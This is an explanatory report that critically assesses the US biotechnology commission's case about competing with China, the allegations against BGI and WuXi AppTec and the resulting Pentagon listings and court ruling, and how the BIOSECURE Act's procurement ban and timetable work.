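# The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, Competition with China and the BIOSECURE Act

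## The commission and its argument that biotechnology is a race with China

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) is a temporary advisory body that the US Congress created in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2022, the yearly defence law to which legislators often attach other measures. Congress told it to work out how the United States should develop and protect biotechnology for national security. Biotechnology here means engineering living systems, such as by editing genes, designing proteins, or growing drugs, fuels or chemicals in microbes. In April 2025 the commission reported that China was close to dominating the field. Two measures now put part of its programme into effect. The BIOSECURE Act, which Congress passed in December 2025, restricts federal money for work that uses certain biotechnology suppliers, and an October 2026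 federal rule on American investment abroad includes biotechnology.

The commission's report, NSCEB's *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025), lists eleven commissioners, though the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025) counts twelve. Four of the commissioners are sitting legislators, two from each party: Senators Todd Young, the chair, and Alex Padilla, and Representatives Stephanie Bice and Ro Khanna. The vice chair, Michelle Rozo, works at In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that supports the national security community, according to a trade-press article, BioCentury's *U.S. risks ceding biotech to China, commission warns* (2025). All the commissioners approved the report, after two years of work and interviews with more than 1,800 people.

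The commission makes 49 recommendations and asks for at least $15 billion over five years. A third of that money would go to one research programme on making biology "predictably engineerable". The measures aimed at China cost almost nothing, and the commission budgets no money for the ban on Chinese suppliers, the investment rules or export controls.

The commissioners wrote that the statute dissolves the commission eighteen months after its report, which would have been October 2026, but it still exists and was issuing material in November. NSCEB (2026) gave 31 December 2026 as the day its authority expires in its September newsletter, without explaining the later date. By August 2026, Congress had enacted 25 of the commission's recommendations, in full or in part.

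### The argument and its premises

The commission never sets out its argument in one place. Pieced together from the executive summary and the introduction, it runs like this:

- The Chinese government has treated biotechnology as a strategic priority for twenty years.
- Military-Civil Fusion, the Chinese policy of removing barriers between civilian research and industry and the military, turns civilian gains in biotechnology into military ones.
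- China will repeat a pattern from other industries: "steal" foreign technology, "scale" it until the rest of the world depends on Chinese supply, then "strangle" that supply.
- Biotechnology is nearing a breakthrough comparable to the arrival of ChatGPT, and if China gets there first, the United States will never catch up.
- The United States therefore has three years in which to innovate faster "and slow China down".

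The claim about priorities is the best documented of these. China announced plans for biotechnology industrial bases in 2007 and named the field a "strategic emerging industry" in 2011, which brought financing and subsidies. The commission's source for the full twenty years is a think-tank study, ITIF's *How Innovative Is China in Biotechnology?* (2024), which describes official milestones for the industry and signs that it is becoming more innovative. *China advances biotech innovation* (Zhu, 2026), published in the state-run China Daily, also reports that the five-year plan for 2026–30 makes biomanufacturing a priority.

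The commission has good evidence of what China intends with Military-Civil Fusion, but much less evidence of results. It cites a State Department advisory board and the Pentagon's yearly report on Chinese forces as sources for China's aim of having a "world-class military" by 2049. It also quotes President Xi Jinping's 2020 instruction to bring biosecurity into the national security system, but concedes that Xi was arguing for a biosecurity law at the time. The introduction names fields in which China wants military uses, including gene editing and human-machine teaming, but does not name any product that has reached Chinese troops.

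The evidence for stealing and scaling consists largely of allegations about two companies, the genomics group BGI and the drug contractor WuXi AppTec. The commission's example of strangling comes from outside biotechnology. In late 2024 China stopped exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need. The commission quotes a government estimate that a complete cut-off could take $3.4 billion off American GDP, which is roughly a hundredth of one per cent. The episode is good evidence that Beijing will use a supply chain as a weapon, but not that doing so causes much damage. A shortage of medicines, however, would plainly do more harm than its effect on GDP would show.

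The claim that the loser can never catch up is the least supported. NSCEB cites no source for it, and two examples in its own report count against it. The United States flew first, fell behind in military aviation before the First World War and, according to the commissioners, recovered in time to dominate the skies in the Second. China's rise in biotechnology, which the report documents at length, is also a case of a country catching up from far behind in about a decade.

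The commissioners open with a fictional scenario that connects these parts of the argument. Researchers in Shanghai, backed by Chinese investment, develop a drug that in effect ends cancer, and Americans use it for years and come to depend on it. When a crisis over Taiwan comes to a head, the Chinese Communist Party uses that dependence as leverage and stops exports. Doctors ration what is left, and crowds demand that Washington abandon Taiwan while American firms scramble to start their own production.

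Military-Civil Fusion plays no part in this scenario, and it doesn't matter much who discovered the drug, because the harm comes from where the factories are. A drug invented in Boston but made only in Shanghai would give Beijing the same hold, while production under licence in New Jersey would leave it very little, even if the drug were invented in Shanghai. The scenario is a decent argument for stockpiles, second suppliers and factories at home. It is an odd argument for slowing Chinese research, since in the scenario that research stops Americans dying of cancer until the crisis comes.

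### The growth figures

Four statistics carry much of the report's alarm, and they differ a great deal in quality.

The commission's weakest figure is a 400-fold increase in Chinese spending on biopharmaceutical research and development over a decade. The commission cites a December 2024 article on Labiotech, a trade news site, and gives neither a starting amount nor a final one. The figure is hard to believe for a whole industry. It implies growth of about 82% a year, so a sector spending $20 billion at the end of the decade would have spent $50 million at the start. Perhaps it describes a small group of young companies, but as it stands it is not reliable evidence.

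The market value of Chinese biotechnology firms grew 100-fold between 2016 and 2021, to $300 billion. Market value is based on what investors would pay for shares, and the total includes a company's whole value from the day it lists, so many new listings can look like growth from almost nothing. The figures also end in 2021. *The Growing Pains Of Chinese Biotech*, written later by the industry-data firm Citeline, describes a financing crunch that hit start-ups in China particularly hard.

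Clinical trials are firmer ground. Companies with headquarters in China launched 3% of the world's trials in 2013 and 28% in 2023, according to the IQVIA Institute, a research body that follows the drug industry. That is a ninefold rise in share. (The heading on the commission's chart, which has Chinese trials increasing by "25%", confuses percentage points with per cent and so undersells the point.)

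Newer figures show the same trend. The commission's December 2025 staff paper, *The Future of U.S.–China Biotechnology Competition*, reported that China listed more than 7,100 trials on the World Health Organization's registry in 2024, against about 6,000 for the United States. The trials are counted by country rather than by company, so China's total includes the 14.3% run by multinational firms. A trade article, BioVox's *From Copycat to Top Dog*, puts the Chinese share of new drug candidates entering clinical trials at 46%, up from 17% a decade earlier. These figures count a small early safety study the same as a trial with thousands of patients, and none of them shows whether the drugs work.

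The most dramatic reversal is in scientific papers. In 2010 American researchers published 45% of the most highly cited papers in synthetic biology and Chinese researchers 13%, but by 2023 China had 60% and the United States 7%. Citations have some value as a measure of other scientists' attention, but they come well before a product. Synthetic biology is also only one part of biotechnology, although the commission's chart is headed "Biotechnology Research Publications". The credit beside the chart is for an Atlantic Council article on the pharmaceutical trade, apparently carried over from the previous page.

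Licensing deals, in which a drug company pays for the right to develop, make or sell another firm's drug, are better evidence than any of these because the buyer has risked money on its judgment of the science. ITIF (2024) counted 15 such deals by Chinese biotechnology firms in 2019 and 33 in 2023. The December 2025 staff paper found that Chinese companies' share of deals with at least $50 million paid up front rose from 5% in 2022 to 42% in the first quarter of 2025. NSCEB called this a move from "near irrelevance to dominance", which is too strong for 42% in a single quarter, but the change was large and fast. Licensing also bears on the cancer-drug story, because a licence can give an American buyer the right to manufacture the drug.

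### Ahead or behind

In their opening letter, Young and Rozo wrote that the United States "is falling behind in key areas". On page 42, the commission wrote that the country "enjoys the global lead in biotechnology" for now. These claims are compatible, since a country can lead a field overall and trail in parts of it. But the pages on falling behind contain few comparisons with China and mostly list American failings: no federal strategy, a fall in federal research spending from nearly 2% of GDP in the 1960s to 0.6%, slow regulation, and too few skilled workers. These failings show that the United States is behind where the commissioners think it should be, but they don't show that it is behind China.

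The more cautious wording fits an outside assessment by Harvard's Belfer Center, which ranked countries in five technologies in June 2025. NBC DFW reported that the center found the United States ahead in all five, but with a narrow lead in biotechnology, where China had the most immediate chance of overtaking it. *A Biotech Strategy Toolkit*, published in the newsletter ChinaTalk, faults the commission for using "biotech" without separating research from regulation, or pharmaceuticals from agriculture. A single ranking that covers all of these may not mean much.

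The commission holds that Americans are the better inventors and that their weakness is scaling up what they invent. But MERICS, a German institute that studies China, finds that most of China's successes in biotechnology are in the earlier stages of the innovation chain, where the commission considers the United States stronger.

None of these statistics establishes a three-year deadline. The commission's best defence of it is that acting early would cost less than acting late. The US government was slow to notice its dependence on foreign chips and spent heavily to reduce it, and the commissioners present their programme as a way to avoid a similar bill for biotechnology. That is a fair reason to start soon, whether or not the race ends in 2028.

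### Semiconductors as the model

The commission also bases its plan on the comparison with chips. In 2022 Congress subsidised American chip factories through the CHIPS and Science Act, and the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chip technology to China. By the commission's account, the two policies worked together, and American production recovered while China's progress slowed. The commissioners want to combine promotion and restriction in the same way for biotechnology.

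On page 93, NSCEB explains why export controls would work less well for biotechnology than for advanced chips. Such controls work best when a technology passes through a chokepoint, only a few countries can produce it, and those countries agree to withhold it. Advanced chips fit because making them requires extremely specialised machines from a handful of allied countries. Much of the value in biotechnology lies in people, data, intellectual property and industrial know-how, which customs officers cannot stop. Controls on biotechnology equipment would probably delay China less than controls on chips. The recommendation is correspondingly mild. It says Congress "should" direct the Commerce Department to "consider" country-wide controls on specific, highly sophisticated items, whereas every top-priority recommendation in the report begins with what Congress "must" do. The procurement ban and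 the investment rules are both top priorities, so the report relies mainly on them to slow China.

Drug development also differs from chips in who depends on whom, which the commissioners mention without drawing the consequence. With chips, China depended on machines from America and its allies, but in drug development American companies often depend on China. In a 2024 trade-group survey, 79% of American biopharmaceutical companies relied on Chinese contractors for at least some of their manufacturing. The commission's report describes small American firms as choosing between doing business with China and going out of business. ChinaFile's *Closing the U.S. to Chinese Biotech Would Do Far More Harm Than Good* (2022) had argued three years earlier that biotechnology depends more than other high-tech industries on international collaboration, above all between these two countries. If that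 is right, cutting ties slows both countries, and the commission does not estimate which one it slows more.

### Policy on the record, and super-soldiers

The executive summary moves from public record to speculation within a paragraph. The five-year plans, the 2020 biosecurity law and Military-Civil Fusion, which it cites, are Chinese policy. Chinese authorities have also collected genomic data on millions of people in Xinjiang, which the commission describes as a tool for identifying Uyghurs. The summary then speculates about the People's Liberation Army (PLA), describing "genetically enhanced PLA super-soldiers with fused human and artificial intelligence".

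To support its claim about enhanced soldiers, the commission points to official Chinese calls for "population improvement", Chinese research on the genetics of intelligence and the gene-edited babies of 2018. It adds that experts see a willingness to pursue eugenics, but its footnote cites an Associated Press report on forced birth control among Uyghurs, a grave matter that has nothing to do with enhancing anybody. The scientist who edited the babies meant to make them resistant to infection, and he went to prison. None of this is evidence of a programme to breed or edit soldiers. The commissioners themselves class brain-computer interfaces, which the fused soldier would presumably need, among far-future capabilities outside the report's main focus. The idea of enhancing soldiers is also not unique to China, since the commissioners ask the Pentagon to settle ethical principles for enhancing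 its own troops, including with heritable treatments.

BioCentury traced the tone of the whole report to the premise that China is turning science into a weapon. It argued that this premise leads the commission to treat biotechnology as a zero-sum game and to pair help for American industry with measures against China's. One side's advantage can be the other's loss in military matters and supply chains, but the criticism is fair where the commission extends that logic to everything else, since a new medicine can benefit both countries. The commission makes one exception, for work with China "where prudent" on safety standards. BioCentury also pointed out that the commission finished its report before the Trump administration froze billions of dollars in biomedical research funding and pushed out a quarter of the staff of the Food and Drug Administration.

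### The follow-up of June 2026

Fourteen months after the report, the commission published *U.S. vs. China* (2026), a scorecard that compares the two governments on strategy, regulation, infrastructure, investment and data, and concludes that China is "actively running the NSCEB's playbook". The American column consists mainly of bills. A bill to create a national biotechnology strategy, introduced in April 2025, had not become law. Congress had provided $400 million for a network of pilot plants, but the organisers had announced only three sites and opened none. The Chinese column includes government partnerships with 43 companies, announced in 2025, to build such plants, and a new five-year plan that calls for a national data system much like one the commission had proposed.

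This is persuasive as a complaint about American slowness, but the line about the playbook has the order of events mostly backwards. China reformed its drug approvals in the 2010s, the number of its state-backed investment funds peaked in 2021, and its list of 32 molecules for domestic firms to manufacture dates from 2023. The commission's 2025 recommendations are largely things China was already doing. In a press release from NSCEB (2026), Young said that "we are starting to fall behind on innovation and scale-up", which is if anything milder than the letter Young had signed the year before.

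The December 2025 staff paper explains in more detail how China's biotechnology industry developed, though NSCEB's *New Analysis Since April 2025* cautions that such papers do not necessarily represent the commission's official positions. Companies in China often used to wait more than a year for approval to begin a drug trial. Since 2018 they have been able to start unless the regulator objects within a set period, and since 2019 a firm has been able to hold the rights to market a drug without owning a factory, which lets small companies concentrate on discovery. Approvals of innovative drugs rose from 20 in 2019 to 66 in 2023. NSCEB staff wrote that people generally regard China's policies for financing and commercialising biotechnology as "fair and legitimate", but said that theft and predatory pricing reinforce them. They also repeated one informant's claim, which they said they could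 not verify, that every innovative American biotechnology firm has a Chinese "shadow" copying its work at lower cost.

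## The allegations against BGI and WuXi AppTec

The two companies at the centre of the commission's case do different work. BGI, based in Shenzhen, is one of the world's largest genomics groups. It sequences DNA, and its affiliate MGI Tech makes sequencing machines. WuXi AppTec is a contract research and manufacturing company that develops, tests and makes drugs for other companies and sells none of its own. The main worry about BGI is that the Chinese state could obtain people's genetic data through it. American patients rely on medicines made by WuXi AppTec, and the main worry there is that Beijing could threaten to cut them off.

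The claims against the two companies also differ in how far outsiders can check them.

| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| BGI and WuXi AppTec bought American companies and their technology | Public record |
| BGI and MGI have ties to the Chinese military | Pentagon conclusions, published without the evidence |
| BGI and MGI supported genetic testing in Xinjiang | A US government statement citing unnamed reports |
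| Chinese law could force BGI to share its data | A broad reading of a 2020 law |
| WuXi AppTec passed American intellectual property to the Chinese government | Undisclosed intelligence |
| The Chinese state owns part of WuXi AppTec | A Pentagon misreading of an investment fund's holdings |

### BGI and genetic data

NSCEB wrote that "national champions" such as BGI collect data for the Chinese state and are "functionally indistinguishable" from it. To support this argument, the commission cited China's 2020 biosecurity law, which it said set up a national information bank and obliges companies to share all their "biosecurity data and materials" with it. The commission added that, "if interpreted broadly", this requirement would cover human tissue, DNA samples and all clinical trial data.

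The commission hedges this claim and gives no example of Beijing reading the law that way. The broad reading also does not justify singling out BGI, since it would cover any company that runs a drug trial in China. Foreign organisations already apply to China's science ministry for permission to use human genetic material in trials there. The ministry's approvals from October 2022 include applications from Novo Nordisk and the University of Michigan, according to *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Keeping BGI out of the American market would not protect data from those trials.

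A better argument for caution, which doesn't depend on the wording of the law, is that a company in Shenzhen could hardly refuse if the Chinese government demanded its data, and people can't change their genomes after a leak the way they change a password. That justifies some care even without proof of misuse, but only for data that BGI holds. *US bans imports from 3 Chinese biotech companies over forced labor allegations* (Tang, 2026) reports that BGI says it is privately owned, does not serve patients in the United States and has no access to Americans' genetic data. If that is true, the worry is mostly about people in other countries, above all in China.

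BGI bought Complete Genomics, an American sequencing company, in 2012. The commission wrote that the purchase put American technology under the control of the Chinese Communist Party, which follows only if BGI and the Party are in effect the same thing. It also attributes much of BGI's success to state support that let the company sell below market prices. That is plausible, given how heavily China subsidises the industry, but the commission cites no source and gives no figures for the prices or subsidies.

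The Pentagon has published its conclusions about BGI's military ties, but not its reasons for them. BGI and MGI were already on its Section 1260H list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States when Congress passed the BIOSECURE Act, according to FDA Law Blog's *WuXi AppTec's 1260H Listing Brings the BIOSECURE Act Back to Center Stage* (2026). In the June 2026 list, published in the Federal Register as *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), the Pentagon describes BGI as affiliated with the PLA and with China's industry ministry. It also says BGI knowingly accepted help from government programmes tied to military planning, but does not name the programmes. One of its grounds for listing MGI is that the company holds the official title of "Single Champion". The Pentagon also cites this title against the solar panel makers JA Solar and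 Trina Solar, so it is weak evidence of anything military about gene sequencing.

### Xinjiang and the import ban

On 28 October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security announced that it would block imports from BGI Group, BGI Genomics and MGI from the following day, under a law against forced labour in Xinjiang. It alleged that the companies either source materials from the region or work with its government to recruit, move or receive Uyghurs and other persecuted people for forced labour. These accusations are very different, because a company can buy materials from Xinjiang through several middlemen without knowing who produced them, but it cannot help a government transfer workers by accident. The wording that Tang quotes does not specify which accusation applies to BGI.

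The department also said that the three companies had supported genetic testing in Xinjiang, and that such testing helps the Chinese government monitor and repress ethnic minorities. This charge is much closer to BGI's actual business, and it fits the commission's description of mass genomic data collection in Xinjiang. The department cited "credible information, including corporate and government reporting". If the companies' own publications describe the work, outsiders could check the charge fairly easily once they knew which publications to read. Genetic testing is not itself forced labour, but the department connected the two by arguing that surveillance makes repression, including forced labour, easier.

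BGI replied that it "has not engaged in any form of forced labor". China's commerce ministry called the import ban "political manipulation" and promised "necessary measures". Beijing denies any abuses in Xinjiang and defends its policy there as a fight against terrorism. The ban is an administrative decision, not a court's finding, so it adds an official accusation against BGI but little evidence that outsiders can assess.

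### WuXi AppTec and American intellectual property

The gravest allegation against WuXi AppTec is that it "has transferred American IP [intellectual property] to the Chinese government". NSCEB made the allegation in half a sentence of its executive summary, then listed the diseases that the company's ingredients help to treat. The allegation does not appear on page 29, where the commission makes its fuller case against the company.

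On that page, the commission presents WuXi AppTec's acquisition of a number of American firms and their technology as an example of China "exploiting" an open market. The owners of those firms chose to sell, though the commission may be right that the United States should have stopped some of the purchases. The purchases are not evidence that WuXi AppTec betrayed its clients by passing their secrets to a government.

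The public basis for the claim about the Chinese government is 2024 press reports that US intelligence officials had briefed senators on it. The officials' evidence is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whose intellectual property it was, what the Chinese government received, or whether the company acted willingly. Intelligence agencies have good reasons to protect their sources, and the claim may still be true. But the commission stated it as fact, without saying in the text that it came from undisclosed intelligence.

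### The Pentagon's case against WuXi AppTec

WuXi AppTec spent almost two years trying to stay off the Section 1260H list. It briefed Pentagon officials in August 2024, answered their follow-up questions in writing, and was not on the January 2025 list. By then Congress had widened the criteria beyond ownership or control to include affiliation with the Chinese military or certain state bodies. In October 2025 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defence, wrote to the armed services committees that WuXi AppTec belonged on the list. The company did not know about the letter when it met Pentagon officials the next month to argue against being listed. In February 2026 a list naming WuXi AppTec appeared online for about an hour before the Pentagon had it withdrawn.

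The Pentagon finally listed WuXi AppTec on 8 June 2026, hours after receiving another letter from the company disputing the grounds. In a one-sentence public justification, the Pentagon said that the Chinese state indirectly owned part of the company, and that the company was indirectly affiliated with the PLA and with the agency that oversees China's defence science. Unlike BGI's entry, WuXi AppTec's did not describe the company as a contributor to Military-Civil Fusion.

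WuXi AppTec called the listing "mistaken and baseless" in an open letter quoted in Serebrov's *Wuxi Apptec insists it's 'not a Chinese military company'*. A spokesperson said "we do not provide services to the PRC military", according to Fierce Pharma's *WuXi AppTec scores temporary win amid fight over DOD's Chinese military company*. The company sued three days after the listing. It called the decision "the product of political pressure", according to Reuters' *Biotech firm WuXi sues US over allegations it supports China's military* (2026).

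The lawsuit revealed the internal Pentagon report behind the public sentence. On 7 August the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered the Pentagon to stop enforcing the listing while the case continued. The judge, James Boasberg, concluded that the Pentagon had probably misdescribed its sources for all three of its grounds.

The ownership claim came from web posts about an investment fund belonging to AVIC, a state-owned aviation group. WuXi AppTec shares made up 5.32% of the fund. The Pentagon mistook this for a 5.32% stake in the company, held by AVIC through the fund. WuXi AppTec calculated that such a stake would have been worth about $850 million, more than 40 times the fund's total assets. It put the fund's actual holding at about $200,000, or 0.001% of the company.

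The Pentagon based both claims of affiliation on the Chinese science ministry's approvals for drug studies. It said WuXi AppTec had received approval to run studies with universities that the defence-science agency supervises, and one with the PLA's General Hospital. But the applicants were other organisations, mostly global drug companies, and the ministry listed WuXi AppTec or its subsidiaries only as outside laboratories. Novo Nordisk was the applicant for the study at the military hospital. Boasberg pointed out that the same reasoning would make the University of Michigan a Chinese military company, since it had applied to run a study at a hospital affiliated with one of those universities.

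This was a bad loss for the Pentagon because courts defer heavily to the government on national security, and only one of its three grounds had to be sound. The Pentagon identified no classified intelligence, and none of its grounds was the alleged transfer of intellectual property. Good evidence of such a transfer might well have helped show the "close formal or informal association" that the law requires. The absence of that evidence counts somewhat against the allegation, though an agency may prefer to lose a case rather than expose a source.

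Boasberg's ruling was preliminary, and it left the Pentagon free to list WuXi AppTec again on better grounds. He wrote that the laboratory work might be relevant to affiliation if the Pentagon described it accurately. The Pentagon declined to say in August whether it would appeal, then removed the company from the list in November "without prejudice to relisting", according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Pentagon Mistook a Fund's Portfolio for a Company's Owner* (2026).

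*WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run press, cited experts who saw the outcome as proof that Washington's national-security narrative lacks a factual basis. One ruling about one company cannot prove that, and it did not affect the listings of BGI and MGI. But their entries now deserve less trust without other evidence, because WuXi AppTec's entry looked just as firm before a judge reviewed the file.

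### How far American drugmakers depend on WuXi AppTec

The commission calls WuXi AppTec "the new Huawei", after the Chinese telecoms company that the United States has tried to keep out of its networks. By this the commission means that WuXi AppTec grew on American technology and that Americans now depend on it. The company also depends on American customers, who provided about 70% of its revenue in 2025, compared with only 15% from Chinese customers. Its founder and controlling shareholder, Ge Li, is a US citizen, as are most of its directors and senior managers. Beijing could still give orders to factories in China, but an export ban would wreck one of the country's most successful drug companies, whereas halting gallium sales did China far less economic harm.

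WuXi AppTec is also finishing a factory in Delaware, at a cost of about $600 million. Chinese customs officers could not hold back medicines made there, so the factory partly addresses the risk in the commission's story about a cancer drug made only in China. The factory would still have a Chinese parent company, and perhaps Chinese suppliers.

NSCEB makes its strongest claim when it describes the American biopharmaceutical industry as "utterly reliant" on WuXi AppTec. Its evidence is the 2024 trade-group survey. On page 8, NSCEB reports that 79% of companies depend on WuXi AppTec and other companies based in China for "at least some component of their manufacturing". On page 29, it reports the survey again but omits the words "at least some component", immediately after the sentence that uses the phrase "utterly reliant".

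The missing words change the meaning a great deal, because with them a company that buys one chemical from China counts the same as a company that makes its only drug there. The figure also combines WuXi AppTec with its Chinese competitors, so it cannot show how many companies rely on WuXi AppTec. It is a share of companies, and does not measure how many medicines or patients a cut-off would affect, or how many of the companies have a second supplier. The survey supports the claim that most American drug companies use some Chinese contractor, but not the claim that they are "utterly reliant".

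The commission's own trade figure is more modest, with China supplying up to 28% of American imports of active pharmaceutical ingredients, the substances that make medicines work, in each year from 2014 to 2022. Reliance can be much heavier for a single drug. As of 2024, WuXi AppTec was making much of the active ingredient in Eli Lilly's obesity drug Zepbound, according to Bloomberg Law's *Pentagon Names WuXi AppTec on Chinese Military List* (2026). Cases like this don't show up in an industry-wide average, and a list of medicines with only one source would support the commission's argument better than the survey.

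How serious such cases are depends on how quickly a drugmaker can change contractors. Joseph Damond, an industry expert who gave evidence for WuXi AppTec, said that a new contractor may have to validate the manufacturing process again, take over the testing methods and help with new submissions to the Food and Drug Administration. He compared this to restarting "a long, expensive and risky process all over again". The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia accepted the point but did not estimate the time or cost. WuXi AppTec had an interest in making switching sound hard, because it needed to show that customers who left would not come back. But the description also supports the commission's case, since a drugmaker that needs years to change supplier cannot do it during a crisis over Taiwan.

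### Customers since the listing

Within weeks of the listing, one American drug company had paused all dealings with WuXi AppTec, another had put every joint project on hold, and two had ended or redirected programmes because they wanted to keep or obtain government funding. A long-standing customer then dropped the company. A supplier suspended shipments, and an online marketplace for research services blocked orders unless the customer had a special exception. These accounts come from WuXi AppTec's chief executive, who had an incentive to emphasise the damage, but the judge found them specific enough to show harm.

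The losses involve around a dozen of more than 1,000 customers in the United States. The Pentagon argued that the losses were trivial compared with annual revenue of $6.7 billion. Boasberg answered that they came to millions of dollars and were still growing.

WuXi AppTec was growing quickly before the Pentagon listed it. Its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was 39.4% higher than a year earlier, according to Pharmaceutical Technology's *WuXi AppTec hits back after being named in Pentagon's Chinese military list*. Those were the first months after Congress passed the BIOSECURE Act, so the Act by itself had not driven customers away in large numbers. The company's Shanghai shares fell to 88 yuan the day after the Pentagon's listing but closed at 161 yuan on 10 August, the first trading day after the ruling, according to Yicai's *WuXi AppTec Rises After Judge Blocks US From Labeling Biotech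 Firm* (2026). That day they reached their highest price in about five years.

The listing was in force for only two months. A nervous customer could cancel a new project in that time, but moving an established drug to another factory takes far longer. The cancellations show how strongly federal funding influences drugmakers, but not whether the industry could replace WuXi AppTec if it had to.

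## How the BIOSECURE Act and the investment controls work

Under the BIOSECURE Act, a company with a government contract, grant or loan may not use a listed supplier's biotechnology for the work being funded. The Act does not impose a general ban on American companies working with BGI or WuXi AppTec. Outbound investment controls, which restrict what Americans may finance abroad, have their own statute and timetable. The commission called for the procurement ban in recommendation 2.5b and for investment rules in 3.3a.

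### From five names to a list

The procurement ban predates the commission's report. A 2024 bill named five companies of concern, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray: BGI, MGI, Complete Genomics, WuXi AppTec and WuXi Biologics, which makes protein-based drugs under contract. It would have let contractors keep existing agreements with the five until January 2032. The bill did not pass as a standalone measure, and legislators then left it out of the NDAA for fiscal year 2025 (Covington, *BIOSECURE Act Moves Closer to Enactment*, 2025).

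In April 2025 NSCEB recommended that Congress stop companies that work with national security agencies or the health department from using "certain Chinese biotechnology suppliers". Its summary of the recommendation (2.5b) does not name the suppliers, and neither does Section 851 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2026, which President Trump signed into law on 18 December 2025. Section 851 applies to every executive agency, so it covers the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), one of the main federal buyers of medicines, which the commission's wording leaves out. Existing contracts have a five-year grace period that starts when the government rewrites its procurement rules.

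The commission and the Act's sponsors clearly agreed, but it is much harder to show that the commission shaped the text. Senators Bill Hagerty and Gary Peters, neither of them a commissioner, offered an early version in July 2025 under the title that Congress later enacted, according to the Congressional Record (2025). Dropping the company names brought the law closer to 2.5b, and four commissioners were sitting in Congress at the time, so the commission may well have helped. The House passed the defence act by 312 to 112 and the Senate by 77 to 20, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*, but those votes were on a whole year's defence policy, so they don't show whether the commission shaped the text.

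### Two ways onto the list

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) decides which suppliers are biotechnology companies of concern. For a company already on the Pentagon's Section 1260H list, OMB needs to find only that it is involved in biotechnology. For any other company, OMB must also find that a foreign adversary's government controls it and that it poses a risk to national security. Evidence of such a risk could be ties to a foreign military, passing people's genetic or other biological data to a foreign adversary's government, or collecting such data without consent.

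Being on the Pentagon's list is therefore not enough to trigger the ban, as Hogan Lovells' *Time to assess BIOSECURE risk* (2026) points out. But it removes most of what OMB would otherwise have to prove. The Pentagon's June 2026 list included the biotechnology companies BGI, MGI, Complete Genomics, Novogene and Origincell. WuXi Biologics was not on it, and the Pentagon has since removed WuXi AppTec, so OMB would have to prove everything the ban requires for either company.

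OMB's first list is due by 18 December 2026. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026) called it "forthcoming" on 27 October, and there were no reports by early December that OMB had published it.

A company that OMB designates on its own findings has 90 days to contest the decision before OMB can publish its name. To give WuXi AppTec the full 90 days before the deadline for the first list, OMB would have had to notify it by 19 September, when a court order was blocking the Pentagon's listing of the company. If OMB sent no notice by then, WuXi AppTec is unlikely to be on the first list, though OMB must update the list every year.

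### The timetable

The ban does not start when OMB publishes its list. OMB must first issue guidance, and then officials must revise the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's rulebook for buying goods and services. If every office uses all the time the statute allows, the dates are these:

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| OMB publishes its first list | One year after enactment | 18 December 2026 |
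| OMB issues guidance | 180 days after the list | 16 June 2027 |
| Officials revise the procurement rules | One year after the guidance | 16 June 2028 |
| Ban starts for companies on the Section 1260H list | 60 days after the revision | 15 August 2028 |
| Ban starts for companies that OMB designates itself | 90 days after the revision | 14 September 2028 |
| Protection for existing contracts ends | Five years after the revision | 16 June 2033 |

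Morrison Foerster's *BIOSECURE Act Update* (2025) says the ban could theoretically start earlier but expects officials to use most of the time they are allowed. The ban could also start later if officials miss the deadline for revising the rules, because the last three periods run from that revision.

This is slow by the commission's standard, since its three-year deadline falls in April 2028, four months before the ban has to apply to anyone. Companies can react much sooner, as some of WuXi AppTec's customers did, but the law doesn't yet require them to.

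### Which sales the ban affects

Suppose an American company sells a cancer drug, and a listed Chinese supplier grows the active ingredient in living cells. The company also has a federal grant to develop a second drug, and it pays the same supplier to do some of the laboratory work. Once the ban is in force, it affects the company's income as follows:

| Source of income | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
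| A new contract to supply the cancer drug to the VA | Yes |
| A VA contract signed before the ban starts | Not until June 2033 |
| A new federal grant that pays for the supplier's laboratory work | Yes |
| Prescriptions that Medicare or Medicaid pays for | No |
| Sales to private hospitals and insurers | No |
| Medical supplies the government buys in response to a declared public health emergency | No |

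The ban does not cover Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older and poorer Americans, because they reimburse the cost of medicines rather than buying them. However, a manufacturer normally needs an agreement with the VA before Medicaid, or the part of Medicare that covers drugs given by doctors, will pay for its products. A company that lost its VA business because of a Chinese supplier could therefore have lost payments from these much larger programmes as well. To prevent this, the Act treats a manufacturer as compliant if the ban is the only obstacle to a VA agreement.

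In theory, the company could keep its supplier for Medicare patients and use another for the VA. Werner, Wong and colleagues (2026) warn in *WuXi AppTec Added to DOW's 1260H List* that separating the two may be "difficult or impossible". If so, the company must either give up its government contracts or change supplier for everyone. Its choice will depend on how much the federal business is worth, so a company that sells little to the government may reasonably keep the supplier.

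The ban applies only if a company knows that its work for the government will require a listed supplier's equipment or services, but Werner and colleagues caution that deliberate ignorance is no defence. The Act also covers work on "biological materials" without defining them. An ingredient grown in cells plainly qualifies, but lawyers could dispute whether one made by ordinary chemistry does. OMB can widen the definition of covered equipment and services if it judges that national security requires it.

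The exemptions protect patients but leave much of the dependence the commission described in place. A drug that Americans get mainly through Medicare or private insurance could still come entirely from one Chinese factory in 2035. The Act addresses the concern about genetic data somewhat better, since a university that wants federal research grants will have a strong reason not to use BGI's sequencing for grant-funded work. But a private clinic with no federal contracts or grants could keep using it.

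### Due process and drug supply

The 2024 bill was flawed because it named companies in the statute itself, which gave them no hearing and no agency decision to contest. Supporters of naming could reply that no supplier has a right to the government's business, and that a careful customer may drop a supplier on suspicion. That is a good argument for a single purchase, but a public label also drives away a company's private customers.

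Section 851 addresses the objection for companies that OMB designates on its own findings. OMB must give these companies its reasons, as far as national security allows, and 90 days to contest the decision. It may also suggest changes that would lead it to revoke the designation.

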